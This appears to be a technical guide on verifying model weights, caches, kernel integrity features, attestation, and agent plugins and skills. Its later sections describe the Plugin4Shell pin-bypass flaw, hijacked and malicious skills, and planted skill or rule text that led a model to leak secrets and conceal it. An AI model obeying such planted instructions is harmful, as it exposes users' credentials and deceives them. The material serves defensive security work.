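Some of the paper's other numbers make its claims harder to interpret. It gives 32 GB/s as the speed of the link between ordinary memory and the GPU. One gigabyte would take about 31 milliseconds to cross that link, so the claim of less than a millisecond could apply only to data already on the GPU. The estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. The paper estimates several minutes to check 100 GB, but 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.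 A check that takes seconds is still plausible in principle. At 32 GB/s, the example weights would cross the link in about 4.4 s if the disk could supply them that fast, and Gan and Ghodsi's results suggest that hashing would add little time.

### When only part of the model changes

An adapter doesn't change the base weights, so the digests of the base files stay the same. If the company adds a 500 MB adapter to its model, node 17 can hash the adapter in about 1.5 s at 310 MiB/s, compared with 431 s for the base. If the company serves 20 customers with an adapter each, a node that has already hashed the base needs another 31 s to hash all the adapters. Hashing the full model again for each customer would take 2.4 hours.

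The model team still has to sign a new manifest because the list of files has changed. The verifier has to apply the policy again, since its old verdict doesn't cover the new list, but it can reuse the cached digests of the base files. One signature should cover the base and the adapter together. If the team signed them separately, an attacker could combine a genuine adapter with a genuine base model it was never tested with.

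Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can also change only a few layers of the base weights. The amount of hashing then depends on how finely the manifest divides the model. For example, a team might retrain four neighbouring layers, totalling 7 GB, in a model with 80 layers of equal size.

| The manifest has a digest for | Data to hash again | Time at 310 MiB/s |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, in one file | 140 GB | 7 min |
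| Each of 28 files of 5 GB | 10 to 15 GB | 31 to 46 s |
| Each layer | 7 GB | 22 s |

Sentry can compute a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model. Gan and Ghodsi intend the per-layer digests for fine-tuning audits, to confirm that the frozen layers stayed the same. They are somewhat slower to compute, because separate trees for many small layers leave less work to run in parallel. For a model with 932 layers, the signed record also grows from 558 bytes to 294 KB, which is still tiny compared with the weights.

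Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of all the blocks instead of combining them in a tree. When a block changes, the machine subtracts the old digest from the total and adds the new one. Addition gives the same total in any order, so Sentry hashes each block together with its position to prevent an attacker from rearranging the blocks undetected. Lattice hashing suits datasets, where people often add or remove single examples, and Gan and Ghodsi use it for them.

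Neither method helps if every weight changes, because the node then has to hash the whole model again. Every weight changes when the team merges an adapter into the base weights, retrains all the layers, or quantizes the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits.

Spoczynski and Melara propose using a Merkle tree to find the parts that two versions share and reuse the earlier results for those parts. The tree shows that version 8 is meant to have the same base weights as version 7, but node 17 has to read its copy of those weights to check that it is still intact. A node that skips the unchanged layers is therefore relying on its cached digests from version 7.

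## Keeping the checked weights and the loaded weights the same

Node 17 can reuse its digests from version 7 only if the files haven't changed since it computed them. The cached digests can't confirm that, so the operator has to work out who could have written to the storage in the meantime. On node 17, that could be the script that downloads models, another container that shares the weights folder, an administrator, or, if the disk is remote, the company that runs the storage. A failing disk can also change data without anyone writing to it. If the operator can rule out all of these, or if the machine would detect the change, a restart may use the cached digests. Otherwise the node has to read all 140 GB again.

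Reusing a digest deliberately lengthens the time between checking the weights and loading them. Relying on last month's digest instead of hashing the weights just before loading extends that gap from minutes to a month, and an intruder needs only one write during the gap to alter the weights.

### A loader that opens the file twice

A gap can exist even without a cache. The paper by Spoczynski and Melara prints a PyTorch loader that works as follows:

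1. Open the model file by its path and read all of it into memory.
2. Compute a SHA-384 digest of those bytes on the GPU.
3. Create a result that contains the digest and marks the model as verified.
4. If the caller supplied signers' keys, check the signatures and add the outcome to the result.
5. Stop with an error if the result does not mark the model as verified.
6. Open the file again by the same path and load the model from it.

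Between steps 1 and 6, an intruder who can write to the folder can move another file to that path. The digest then matches the old file, but the server loads the new one. PyTorch's loading function reads a pickle-based format, so loading the new file could also run code if the settings allow it.

The listing also never compares the digest with an expected value. Step 3 always sets the verified mark to true, so the error in step 5 can't occur if the caller supplies no keys. The full software may include a comparison, since the listing shows only the key methods and the paper's pseudocode for very large models ends with one. However, the hashing function in the paper's Rust interface also receives no expected digest, only the model's bytes, their length and a speed setting, yet it returns a field for whether the model passed.

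The loader code printed in the paper leaves a gap between checking the model and using it. It hashes one copy on the GPU, discards it, and loads another copy from disk into ordinary memory. The paper presents its GPU design as free of this gap because the GPU both checks and runs the model.

A safer loader would build the model from the bytes it has just hashed, as the TDX system for private adapters does. This takes extra memory, but if the weights are in 28 files of 5 GB, the loader can read, check and build one file at a time and needs only about 5 GB extra. Keeping the file open between the check and the load is a weaker fix. It protects against an intruder who moves a new file to the path, but another process can still overwrite the open file's contents.

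Hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory, as Gan and Ghodsi do, also removes the risk that the file on disk changes between being checked and being loaded, because the GPU hashes the copy it will use to answer requests. The server must then refuse all requests until the digest matches.

### Folders, digest names and read-only mounts

Download caches are usually ordinary writable folders, where a cached digest is only as reliable as the accounts that can write there. If the download program finds a file with the expected name, it skips the download, typically without hashing the file again. The company can reduce the risk by giving the download script its own account and the model server read-only access. But an intruder with administrator rights can still write anywhere on the node, so restarting from such a folder requires hashing the weights in full.

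Storage can also name each file by its digest, so that the first weight file might be called 9c1f… instead of "weights-01". Spoczynski and Melara recommend this for large collections of models and write that any change to the data results in a different address, which makes tampering immediately detectable. This is true if all writes go through the storage system, which gives new data a new name. But the name is in effect another cached digest. If an intruder edits the file directly, the name doesn't change, and nobody finds the mismatch until a program hashes the file.

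Naming files by their digests still prevents accidents, because a new version never overwrites an old one. It also lets versions that share a file use a single copy. The download script should save each file under a temporary name, hash it, and rename it only if the digest is correct, so that an interrupted download never gets a trusted name.

A read-only mount attaches storage so that programs using that mount cannot write to it. If the model server's container mounts the weights this way, an intruder who takes over the server can't plant altered weights for the next restart. But the data may still be changed outside that mount. The download script may have the same folder mounted as writable on the node, and the operator of a remote disk can change its contents directly. The node can skip the full hash only if nobody can change the data outside the read-only mount, for example because the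 storage system has made a fixed snapshot and the company trusts that system to keep it fixed.

### Files that the kernel checks as it reads them

Linux can rule out most of these writers as a source of changed weights. Its fs-verity feature makes an individual file's contents permanently read-only and checks the data against a Merkle tree each time the kernel reads it from disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes the feature as a way to hash a file in constant time, with the caveat that reads of altered data fail only when a program reaches that data.

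A program protects a file by enabling fs-verity on it, which fails if any process has the file open for writing. Otherwise, the kernel reads the whole file, builds the tree, usually from 4,096-byte blocks, and stores it on the same disk. With SHA-256, the tree takes up about 1/127 of the file's size, or 1.1 GB for the example weights. Once fs-verity is enabled, nobody can open the file for writing, and a program can get its fs-verity digest without reading the contents.

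Like any Merkle root, the fs-verity digest doesn't match the ordinary digest in the manifest, so node 17 has to connect the two. The order of the steps matters:

1. Download the file and enable fs-verity, which freezes the contents.
2. Compute the ordinary digest and compare it with the signed manifest.
3. Store the file's name and its fs-verity digest where only the verifier can write.

If the node checked the file's digest before freezing the file, an intruder could change the file in between, and the node would freeze the altered version. Installation reads the file twice, once to build the hash tree and once to compute the ordinary digest. Each node has to build its own trees because the kernel doesn't accept prebuilt ones.

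At a restart, the loader opens each of the 28 files, gets its digest from the kernel, compares that with the stored value, and reads the weights from the file it already has open. If an intruder has replaced a file, either the digest won't match or the digest request will fail because the new file has no fs-verity protection. The loader must treat both cases as a failed check. It needs to compare digests because fs-verity doesn't stop anyone from renaming, deleting or replacing a protected file.

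The kernel still hashes the weights during the restart, but it does so while loading them instead of in a separate pass. Each block read from disk needs one hash, and most of the tree above it will already be in memory from earlier blocks. Blocks still in memory from an earlier, verified read need no new hash. The repeated checks also protect against disk firmware that returns altered data after the file has passed an earlier check.

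Several limits matter for model weights:

- Copying a protected file or restoring it from a backup gives an ordinary file, so the receiving node has to enable fs-verity again.
- The filesystems that support it (ext4, f2fs and btrfs) are all local, which leaves out weights on a network drive.
- Loaders that use direct I/O to bypass the kernel's memory cache fall back to ordinary reads, which may be slower.
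- The kernel can check a built-in signature each time a program opens the file, but it ignores the certificate's validity dates. An expired certificate would still pass.

The documentation recommends great care with built-in signatures and suggests that a trusted program can check signatures itself. At the example company, that program is the loader.

dm-verity uses the same kind of tree for a whole disk or disk image. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, it checks a block device against a digest and is read-only. The operator supplies the device that holds the data, the device that holds the hashes, and the expected root digest. The company could put version 7 of the model in one image and version 8 in another, and attach the right image when a node starts.

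Because dm-verity covers every block in the image, it also protects file names and the list of files in each folder. An intruder can't add an extra Python file beside the weights or swap the names of two genuine files, as they could with fs-verity if the loader didn't check names. The root digest has to come from a trusted place, such as a signed startup configuration, because every block will match if the intruder can replace both the image and the root digest.

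Neither feature protects against an intruder who controls the kernel, since the kernel does the checking.

### How IMA notices a changed file

Linux also has its own cache of file digests. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files when programs access them, according to a policy the administrator sets. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* page explains that IMA can record the digest in a log, compare it with an approved value and refuse access if they differ, or add it to the system's audit records. IMA doesn't measure contents it has already measured.

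To reuse a result safely, IMA must detect whether the file has changed. The Linux-IMA Wiki describes the original method, which used i_version, a counter that the filesystem increases when a file changes. IMA stored the counter and hashed the file again if its value had changed. This worked only if the administrator had mounted the filesystem with support for the counter.

Without a change counter, IMA hashed a file once and missed every later change, according to Hauer's *ima* patch. A node without one would have kept accepting altered weights. Since the patch, if no counter is available, IMA assumes that a file has changed after a program that could write to it closes it.

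Zohar's *ima* patch for overlay filesystems fixed another weakness. An overlay presents several folders as one, and containers commonly use it to place a writable layer over a read-only image. If a program changes a file from the image, the overlay copies it to the writable layer, so the same path now leads to a different file with its own counter. Comparing counters alone can't show whether the file is the same one, so the patch also compares the file's inode number, which identifies it within a filesystem, and the device that holds it.

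A more recent mistake in change detection caused extra work instead of missed changes. Lawler (2026), in *ima*, reported that from kernel 6.13 the XFS filesystem no longer filled in the change value that IMA requested. On an overlay above XFS, IMA compared zero with the file's real counter and so treated the file as changed every time. Lawler's test runs an unchanged program three times, which should produce one audit record but produces several. For 140 GB of weights, the same fault could cause a full hash at every start, and the operator would see a slow service with no sign that the cache had stopped working.

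Lawler proposed using the time of the file's last change if the filesystem supplies no change value. Zohar objected that the description was too broad, since reading the counter directly still worked on local filesystems, and Lawler agreed. Zohar then proposed a patch that uses the change value if there is one, otherwise reads the counter, and assumes the file has changed if neither is available.

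An operator who writes a digest cache for model weights can copy these rules. Each record should include the file's device, inode number, size and change counter, and the program should hash the file again whenever it can't read one of these values. But the counter tracks only writes that go through the filesystem, so it doesn't change when someone alters the data from the storage provider's side or when a disk returns wrong data. fs-verity would detect both.

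IMA keeps its records of checked files in the kernel's memory, so they survive a restart of the model server but not a reboot of the node. If all five of node 17's daily restarts affect only the server, IMA needs to hash the weights just once after each reboot. IMA can also use fs-verity digests instead of full-file digests, which removes the need for that hash.

Security depends heavily on whether the approved value is a plain hash or a signature. IMA can store a plain hash beside the file, and in its enforcing mode it checks the hash on reads and updates it after writes. If an intruder with write permission changes the weights through ordinary writes, IMA stores a new hash that matches the altered file. A signature avoids this problem if the private key is on another machine.

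IMA also logs a violation when a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, or opens a file for writing while another is reading it. Operators can use these entries to spot measurements that may be wrong because the file could have changed between the check and its use. IMA doesn't detect changes to a file's contents in memory after access, which its documentation lists as out of scope. This matters for weights because many loaders map the file into memory and read from it as needed.

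### Container images in the local store

The company's local tool server arrives as a container image, and some companies also package weights this way. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* guide for its AICR software advises verifying an image by its digest instead of its tag, because a tag can be reassigned to a different image. A Kubernetes cluster can enforce this check at admission. One of the two policy tools in the guide checks only the parts of the cluster that an administrator has labelled for it, so workloads in unlabelled parts go unchecked.

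The digest covers the image as the registry delivers it. During the download, the container runtime checks the data against that digest, then unpacks the layers into ordinary folders on the node. When the service restarts, the runtime usually finds the image already on the node and starts it from the unpacked files without downloading or hashing anything. If an intruder with administrator rights has edited an unpacked file, the digest in the request is still correct and the signature is still valid, so the workload passes admission and the container runs the altered file.

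Setting Kubernetes to pull the image at every start doesn't detect an edited layer, because the node looks up the image's digest in the registry and reuses its local layers if it already has that image. To detect the edit, the company could remove the image from the store and download it again, or protect the store with dm-verity or fs-verity. For a tool server of a few hundred megabytes, a fresh download may be the simplest option.

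### Changes in GPU memory

All of these arrangements protect files. Changing the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory doesn't change the file's digest. Spoczynski and Melara list several ways an attacker could do this, such as exploiting a software bug that lets a program write outside its own memory, or using a malicious device that writes to GPU memory without involving the processor.

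An attacker may not need write permission to change the weights in memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, rapid repeated access to one row of memory can disturb the electrical charges that store bits in neighboring rows until a bit flips. Researchers first demonstrated it on ordinary computer memory and later on the memory of NVIDIA GPUs. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU, so the risk is greatest when several customers share one.

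The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a weight has the value 0.5 in the 16-bit half-precision format, which uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction:

| Flipped bit | Value after the flip |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The example model has about 1.1 trillion bits. A flipped bit in the fraction of one weight would almost certainly go unnoticed, but a weight that is 65,536 times too large can ruin the output of every calculation that uses it.

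Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a small group of bits and usually detect two. Operators can turn it off on some GPUs to gain speed or memory capacity, but should leave it on if other people's code runs on the same hardware. A restart also removes any flipped bits, because the server loads a clean copy of the weights from disk. Between restarts, only hashing the weights in GPU memory again would find flipped bits.

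### What hardware attestation measures

A company that rents its nodes may not trust the node's own report that its weights are intact. Hardware attestation lets a chip in the machine sign a report about the machine's state, so a verifier elsewhere can check it. On many servers this chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which has registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which combines the old value with a new measurement m:

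new value = H(old value, m)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the kernel measures a weight file with digest m1, then a plugin with digest m2. The register then has the value H(H(0, m1), m2). An intruder who later gains control of the node can't remove m1 without restarting the hardware. IMA extends such a register for the files it measures and logs the individual digests. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the log and checks that it matches the value in the signed report.

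The report covers only what the software measured. IMA's first entry is a hash of the registers that describe the startup process, and later entries depend on the administrator's policy. If that policy covers programs but not weight files, even a perfect report contains no information about the weights. A TPM report on the main machine doesn't cover GPU memory either.

An intruder could also save a good report and send it again after changing the files. To prevent this, the verifier uses a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before:

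1. The verifier sends the node a new nonce.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the register values and the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected values.

If node 17 returns Monday's report on Tuesday, the signature is valid but the nonce is wrong. The intruder can't replace the nonce without invalidating the signature. They could still forward the challenge to a clean machine and return its answer, so the verifier also has to know which chip's key belongs to node 17.

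A fresh report can contain an old measurement. If IMA hashed the weights at 06:00, a report signed at noon with a new nonce shows the register's value at noon, but not whether the weights in memory still match the 06:00 measurement.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record that combines the digest of the deployed weights, a hardware report and the public key for checking the service's signed answers. It is one person's draft, not an adopted internet standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026. To protect against replay, each answer has a nonce and a timestamp, and customers should reject answers more than 300 seconds old. The operator attaches the hardware report once, at deployment, and the format has no nonce for it. The draft also doesn't specify whether the hardware measures the weights or the operator just writes their digest next to the report.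 If somebody replaced the weights later, the service could go on signing answers with the old digest.

Software errors can also undermine a genuine hardware signature. In Spoczynski and Melara's Rust code, the hardware attests to the result of the integrity check, which includes the digest and the verified mark. A remote verifier should therefore compare the digest with the signed manifest and ignore the mark. Their paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking as future features that the framework will gain with Intel TDX Connect, a planned extension of Intel's protected virtual machines to devices such as GPUs.

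An uncompromised node can fail attestation after restarting with kexec, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel without resetting the hardware. The TPM register keeps its old value, so the verifier needs the logs from both kernels. If IMA measures a file after the node has loaded the new kernel but before it switches over, the file's entry can be missing from the log, which then no longer matches the register. A full reboot resets the register and clears the problem.

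### What each arrangement allows at restart

| Arrangement | Can the node skip the separate full hash? | What the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writable folder or download cache | No | If it skips the hash anyway, every account that can write to the folder |
| Storage that names files by digest | No, because an edit to the file leaves its name unchanged | If it skips the hash anyway, every account that can write to the store |
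| Read-only mount | Yes, if nobody can write to the same data by another route | Administrators, the storage provider and the disk |
| fs-verity | Yes, if the loader compares each file's fs-verity digest with a stored value | The kernel, the loader and the stored digests |
| dm-verity | Yes | The kernel and the source of the root digest |
| IMA | Yes after a server restart; after a reboot, only with fs-verity digests | The kernel, the filesystem's change counter and the disk |
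| Container image in the node's local store | Only if fs-verity, dm-verity or a similar feature protects the store | The container runtime and whatever protects the store |
| New hash in GPU memory at each load | Yes, because it replaces the hash of the weight files | The GPU, the hashing program and the signed digest |
| Hardware attestation | No, because it reports measurements that other software has to make | The chip's maker, the measuring software and its policy |

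## Checking plugins and agent skills

The example company's plugin is only about 2 MB, so a node has no reason to skip hashing it. The company also needs to know that its nodes run the version it paid to have reviewed, which is harder because many agents fetch updates without asking.

### How a plugin reaches an agent

Red Hat's advice on securing plugins covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a model read and edit code and run commands on a developer's machine. A Claude Code plugin can include shell commands that run at the start of every session, scripts, prompts the user can call up, settings for tool servers, and skill files, whose text becomes part of the model's instructions. All of these have the user's permissions and run outside any sandbox.

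Agents usually find plugins through a marketplace, which is a catalogue file that lists where to fetch each one. GitHub's *cli plugin reference* describes the catalogue for Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. Each entry gives the plugin's name and its source, which can be a local folder, a GitHub repository or any other Git address. An entry can also include a 40-character commit identifier, which pins the plugin to one version.

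| Step | What happens | Connection to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The marketplace adds an entry for the plugin | None yet |
| Review | A scanner and a person examine the files at one commit | Produces the verdict |
| Pin | The marketplace writes that commit's identifier into the entry | Records which files the verdict covers |
| Fetch | The agent asks Git for the pinned commit | Relies on the verdict |
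| Install | The agent puts the files in its plugin folder | Relies on the verdict |
| Start | The agent loads the skills and runs the startup commands | Relies on the verdict |
| Update | The agent reads the catalogue again and fetches the new commit if the pin has changed | Relies on a new verdict for the new commit |

A Git commit's identifier is a digest of the contents of every file in the commit, along with its message and history. If the agent confirms that the files it received belong to the pinned commit, they are the same files the reviewer saw.

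The pin is optional in Copilot's catalogue, where an entry can give a branch or tag instead. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that Claude Code's marketplace offered no version pinning, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the default branch. This conflicts with the accounts of Plugin4Shell below, in which Claude Code installs plugins at a pinned commit. Operators should check each entry for a full commit identifier instead of assuming the marketplace adds one.

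*Codex CLI Plugin Management from the Terminal* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can add a plugin marketplace at a named release such as v2.1.0. Even if that name always refers to the same version of the marketplace, the plugins listed there can still change unless each entry has its own commit identifier.

Agents also differ in when they update plugins. Copilot CLI updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder. For other marketplaces, the user or an administrator has to turn on automatic updates. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default.

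*Agent Plugins 1.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a format that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published on 6 August 2026. The format covers only how to package skills and tool server settings in a folder that any compatible agent can install. Each agent still fetches the folder with its own code, so a reviewer's verdict on one package may depend on half a dozen installers.

### Plugin4Shell

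In May 2026, researchers at the security company AIR found that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI relied on pins without checking them. They published the finding on 17 September in *Plugin4Shell*.

Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git and installed the files it received as the pinned version, without checking which commit they came from. Git has to look up an identifier before delivering files, and a person who controlled the plugin's repository could make that lookup lead to different code. The marketplace's entry still showed the approved commit, and the agent reported a normal installation.

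Suppose the reviewer approved commit a94a… and the agent requested it, but Git delivered the files of commit 5c07…. The verdict on a94a… was still correct, but the agent wrongly applied it to 5c07… because it identified the files by the commit it had requested rather than the one it had received. A cached verdict fails in the same way if a node looks it up by a file's expected digest instead of one computed from the file.

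*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a fix that takes one line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent checks which commit the files on disk belong to and stops unless that commit matches the pin. The check has to run inside the agent because the agent does the fetching. Even if a marketplace reviews every plugin carefully and writes every pin correctly, an unfixed agent can still install something else.

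An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns malicious, somebody steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. According to AIR's explanation in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, a background update repeats the faulty fetch. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit, the altered code can reach machines that already have the plugin. The label fits Claude Code and Codex best. By default, Copilot updates only plugins from its built-in marketplace, so fewer of its users would get the altered code without doing anything.

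The danger also depended on where the plugin's repository was hosted. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot shared one form of the flaw, which works only on hosts that allow branch names resembling commit identifiers. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow such names, but GitHub doesn't. Gemini CLI had a different form, and AIR writes that limiting plugins to GitHub doesn't prevent it. AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but fewer must have installed a plugin from an exposed host.

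### Which agents have the fix

AIR notified all four vendors in June 2026. The table shows the situation at the end of September, when Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the change, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
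| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had shipped no fix by AIR's publication, and Digital Matters found none in the changelog on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the program and would not fix it |

GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, and GitHub's reference lists any Git address as a valid source. In that reference, GitHub also promises that pinned installs are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". The platform's block supports that promise against this form of the flaw for repositories on GitHub, but AIR's finding contradicts it for other hosts. Until GitHub changes the agent, a company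 that uses Copilot can limit itself to plugins hosted on GitHub, or fetch and check the files itself.

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says was built without the pinning system that the attack relies on. Antigravity therefore has no pin for an attacker to bypass, but a company using it still has to establish which version of a plugin it installed.

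An operator could easily have missed the fixes. Codex's changelog lists its change, but the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover matters such as scrolling and dropped connections and do not mention the fix. The evidence that this version contains it comes from AIR's account and Anthropic's confirmation to AIR. Digital Matters also found no CVE number, the public identifier that many vulnerability scanners use to recognize a flaw. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers would not flag an old version, so the operator has to compare version numbers directly.

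Updating the agent doesn't prove that the plugins already on the machine are the approved ones. An older version may have installed the wrong files, and a check that runs only when the agent fetches a plugin won't examine them until that plugin's next update. The company should hash every plugin folder after upgrading the agent, or delete the plugins and install them again.

### AIR's figures and its interest

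AIR sells a plugin marketplace for companies, so it benefits if community marketplaces look unsafe. It also advertises in its post that customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected. But the core finding doesn't depend on trusting AIR, because OpenAI added the missing check to Codex and described it in the changelog.

AIR's figures about takeovers have no such outside support. AIR calls attacks that take over the repository behind a skill people already use SkillJacking, and it counts 925 hijacked skills and 134,000 affected agents. In an earlier experiment, it published a malicious skill and says it gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Its Plugin4Shell post does not make clear whether outside attackers or its own researchers took over the 925 skills, though Help Net Security reports that AIR found them already hijacked.

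If the agent checks its pins, a takeover doesn't change a pinned plugin. The new owner can add commits, but the approved identifier still refers to the old files. If the new owner deletes the old commit, the fetch fails, so the attacker can only cause an interruption. The danger returns when the marketplace moves the pin to a new commit. A reviewer who approves that commit because the plugin has been reliable for two years is relying on the previous owner's record. A change of ownership should therefore trigger a full review, even if the update is small.

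### What a correct pin leaves out

Even if every agent compared commits correctly, the pin would cover only the files in the repository, and some of what an agent runs comes from elsewhere.

Dependencies are the most ordinary example. Suppose a script in the company's plugin needs version 2.0 or later of a library called report-tools. The reviewer's machine installs 2.1 in March. A node built in June from the same plugin commit installs 2.3, which nobody at the company has examined. Red Hat recommends that plugin maintainers commit lockfiles, which name an exact version of each dependency. A lockfile that also contains digests lets the installer reject a different file published under the same version number.

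A plugin can also download a script when it runs. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes an attack in which a coding agent followed a project's documented setup steps, and one of them fetched a command that gave the attacker access to the developer's account. The command wasn't in the repository, so code reviewers and scanners had little to find. A plugin's script could fetch a command in the same way. The reviewer should reject any plugin that runs downloaded code without first checking it against a digest stored in the plugin.

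For a remote tool server, the plugin's settings contain only an address, so the server's owner can change the tool descriptions without a new commit.

A plugin's marketplace entry can add things that the commit doesn't contain. In Copilot's catalogue, an entry may include tool server settings, which the agent uses if the plugin has none of its own. The catalogue's owner could therefore connect an unchanged plugin to a new server. The company should include the entry in its review and store the entry's digest with the verdict.

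The agent may also read a different skill from the one that was approved. If a project contains a skill with the same name as one in an installed plugin, Copilot CLI uses the project's version and silently ignores the plugin's. A check of the plugin folder would pass even though the model was following the project's instructions. The company can also hash the project's skills or refuse duplicate names.

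Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, shows how unchanged code can pass on harmful instructions. According to Red Hat, researchers at Pluto Security found that Hookify read rule files from the user's project folder and gave their contents to the model through a trusted channel. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, five planted rule files each led the model to leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, because the user had already chosen to trust the folder. A digest check of Hookify would have passed in every test, since the harmful text was in the project folder.

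### Skills that were malicious from the start

A pin preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including malicious content. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported on an audit of 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent. It identified 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, whose skills told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was data-stealing malware. Pinning one of these skills would have kept the malicious version in place, and a malware scan of the skill's own files could have missed a program that users had to download separately.

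Scanners are even weaker against instructions written for the model. Red Hat compares two versions of a skill that checks a project's configuration. The harmless one reads a single file in the project and reports missing settings. The altered one adds a few sentences that tell the model to first read the user's cloud credentials, send them to a web address and not mention it. Tools that analyse code find nothing wrong, because the skill is ordinary prose.

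Red Hat's advice is to read skill files as carefully as code that runs with full permissions, and to look for four things:

- **Reach:** instructions to read files that the task doesn't need, such as stored passwords.
- **Egress:** any step that sends data off the machine, including supposed logging or update checks.
- **Priority language:** phrases such as "always" or "regardless of" that push the model to put the skill ahead of the user's request.
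- **Framing:** harmful instructions in places that reviewers skim, such as setup notes and sample conversations.

None of these is proof of an attack. A skill for managing cloud accounts has a good reason to read cloud credentials, so the reviewer has to judge each instruction against the skill's stated purpose. Nobody could repeat this review at each of the example service's 200 daily starts, so the nodes have to rely on a cached verdict. The company can choose how carefully the reviewer reads and make sure each node applies the verdict only to the files reviewed.

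### A checking procedure

The company can do this by computing one digest for the whole installed folder. The reviewer makes a file list like the manifest for the weights, in a fixed order, and hashes it:

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| mcp.json | e81b… |
| scripts/report.py | 03fa… |
| SKILL.md | 7d20… |
| Digest of the list above | 52c6… |

The verdict belongs to 52c6…, and the marketplace's pin only helps the nodes find the right files.

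Before approval, the reviewer:

1. Fetches the plugin by its full commit identifier into an empty folder and confirms that the files belong to that commit.
2. Installs it the way the nodes will, including the dependencies in the lockfile.
3. Computes the folder's digest, then scans and reads the files.
4. Stores the verdict with the digest, the commit identifier, the catalogue entry's digest and any limits, such as no network access.

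Each node then:

1. Fetches the approved commit into a new folder, confirms the commit, and installs it the same way.
2. Computes the folder's digest and looks for a valid verdict on it.
3. Switches to the new folder if it finds one. If not, it keeps the previous version and reports the problem.
4. Computes the digest again before each start of the agent and refuses to load a folder that doesn't match.

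The check before each start catches changes made outside updates. For example, Copilot CLI loads some plugins in a local marketplace directly from their source folder, so an edit there takes effect in the next session without an installation. Another plugin could also edit the files, since plugins usually run with the same user's permissions. The checking program should therefore run under another account and keep its approved digests where the agent can't write. It must also finish before the agent starts, because a plugin's startup commands run before the user types anything. Making the folder read-only for the agent prevents it from editing the files between the check and the load.

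Harmless differences can cause false alarms. Git can change the line endings in text files, which gives a Windows laptop and a Linux node different digests for the same commit. The reviewer can avoid this by using the same system and settings as the nodes. The digest should also leave out the .git folder, whose contents vary between copies, and the installer should delete that folder so that nothing unchecked remains. Data that the plugin saves while running should go outside the folder being checked. Copilot CLI, for instance, provides a separate writable folder for the tool servers of plugins in the shared format.

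The company can turn off automatic updates on its servers, where they would interfere with its own procedure for installing approved commits. Developers' laptops may need automatic updates for security fixes, so the check can run after every update there. A node that keeps the previous version must also check whether the company has since withdrawn its approval of that version, which can't be determined from a digest.

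At the *Modelstamp* benchmark's speed of 310 MiB/s, hashing the 2 MB plugin takes about 6 ms. Hashing it for all 200 daily starts across the 40 nodes would take a little over a second, compared with about 24 hours for the weights. Opening many small files adds some time, but even a plugin ten times as large would take well under a second per start. A cached digest would save almost no time and add a record that could go out of date, so the company should hash the plugin at every start and cache only the verdict.

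## Checking tool servers

Hashing the plugin's folder covers the settings that connect it to its tool servers, but not the servers themselves. A server needs separate checks of its code, the identity of whoever runs it, and the tool definitions it sends to the model. In the example service, the local server's search_orders tool searches the company's order database. The remote server belongs to a delivery firm, and its track_parcel tool returns a parcel's status.

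| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The node can check the container image before starting it | The company never receives the program |
| Identity | The node starts the process itself | The client checks the address and its certificate |
| Tool definitions | The client can hash every list it fetches | The client can hash every list it fetches |

### Identity

The certificate on an encrypted connection shows that the client has reached whoever controls the server's address, but not what program answers there. If the delivery firm sold its business along with the address, the new owner could get a valid certificate and the client wouldn't notice.

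MCP servers also include a name in their responses. The Model Context Protocol's Python library reference describes that name as self-reported and unverified, suitable for display and logs but never for security. Two servers can use the same name, and each can offer a tool called search. The specification recommends that the client distinguish between tools with the same name, for example by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. The company should take that identifier from its own configuration. Otherwise, a malicious server could report the order server's name and receive calls meant for it.

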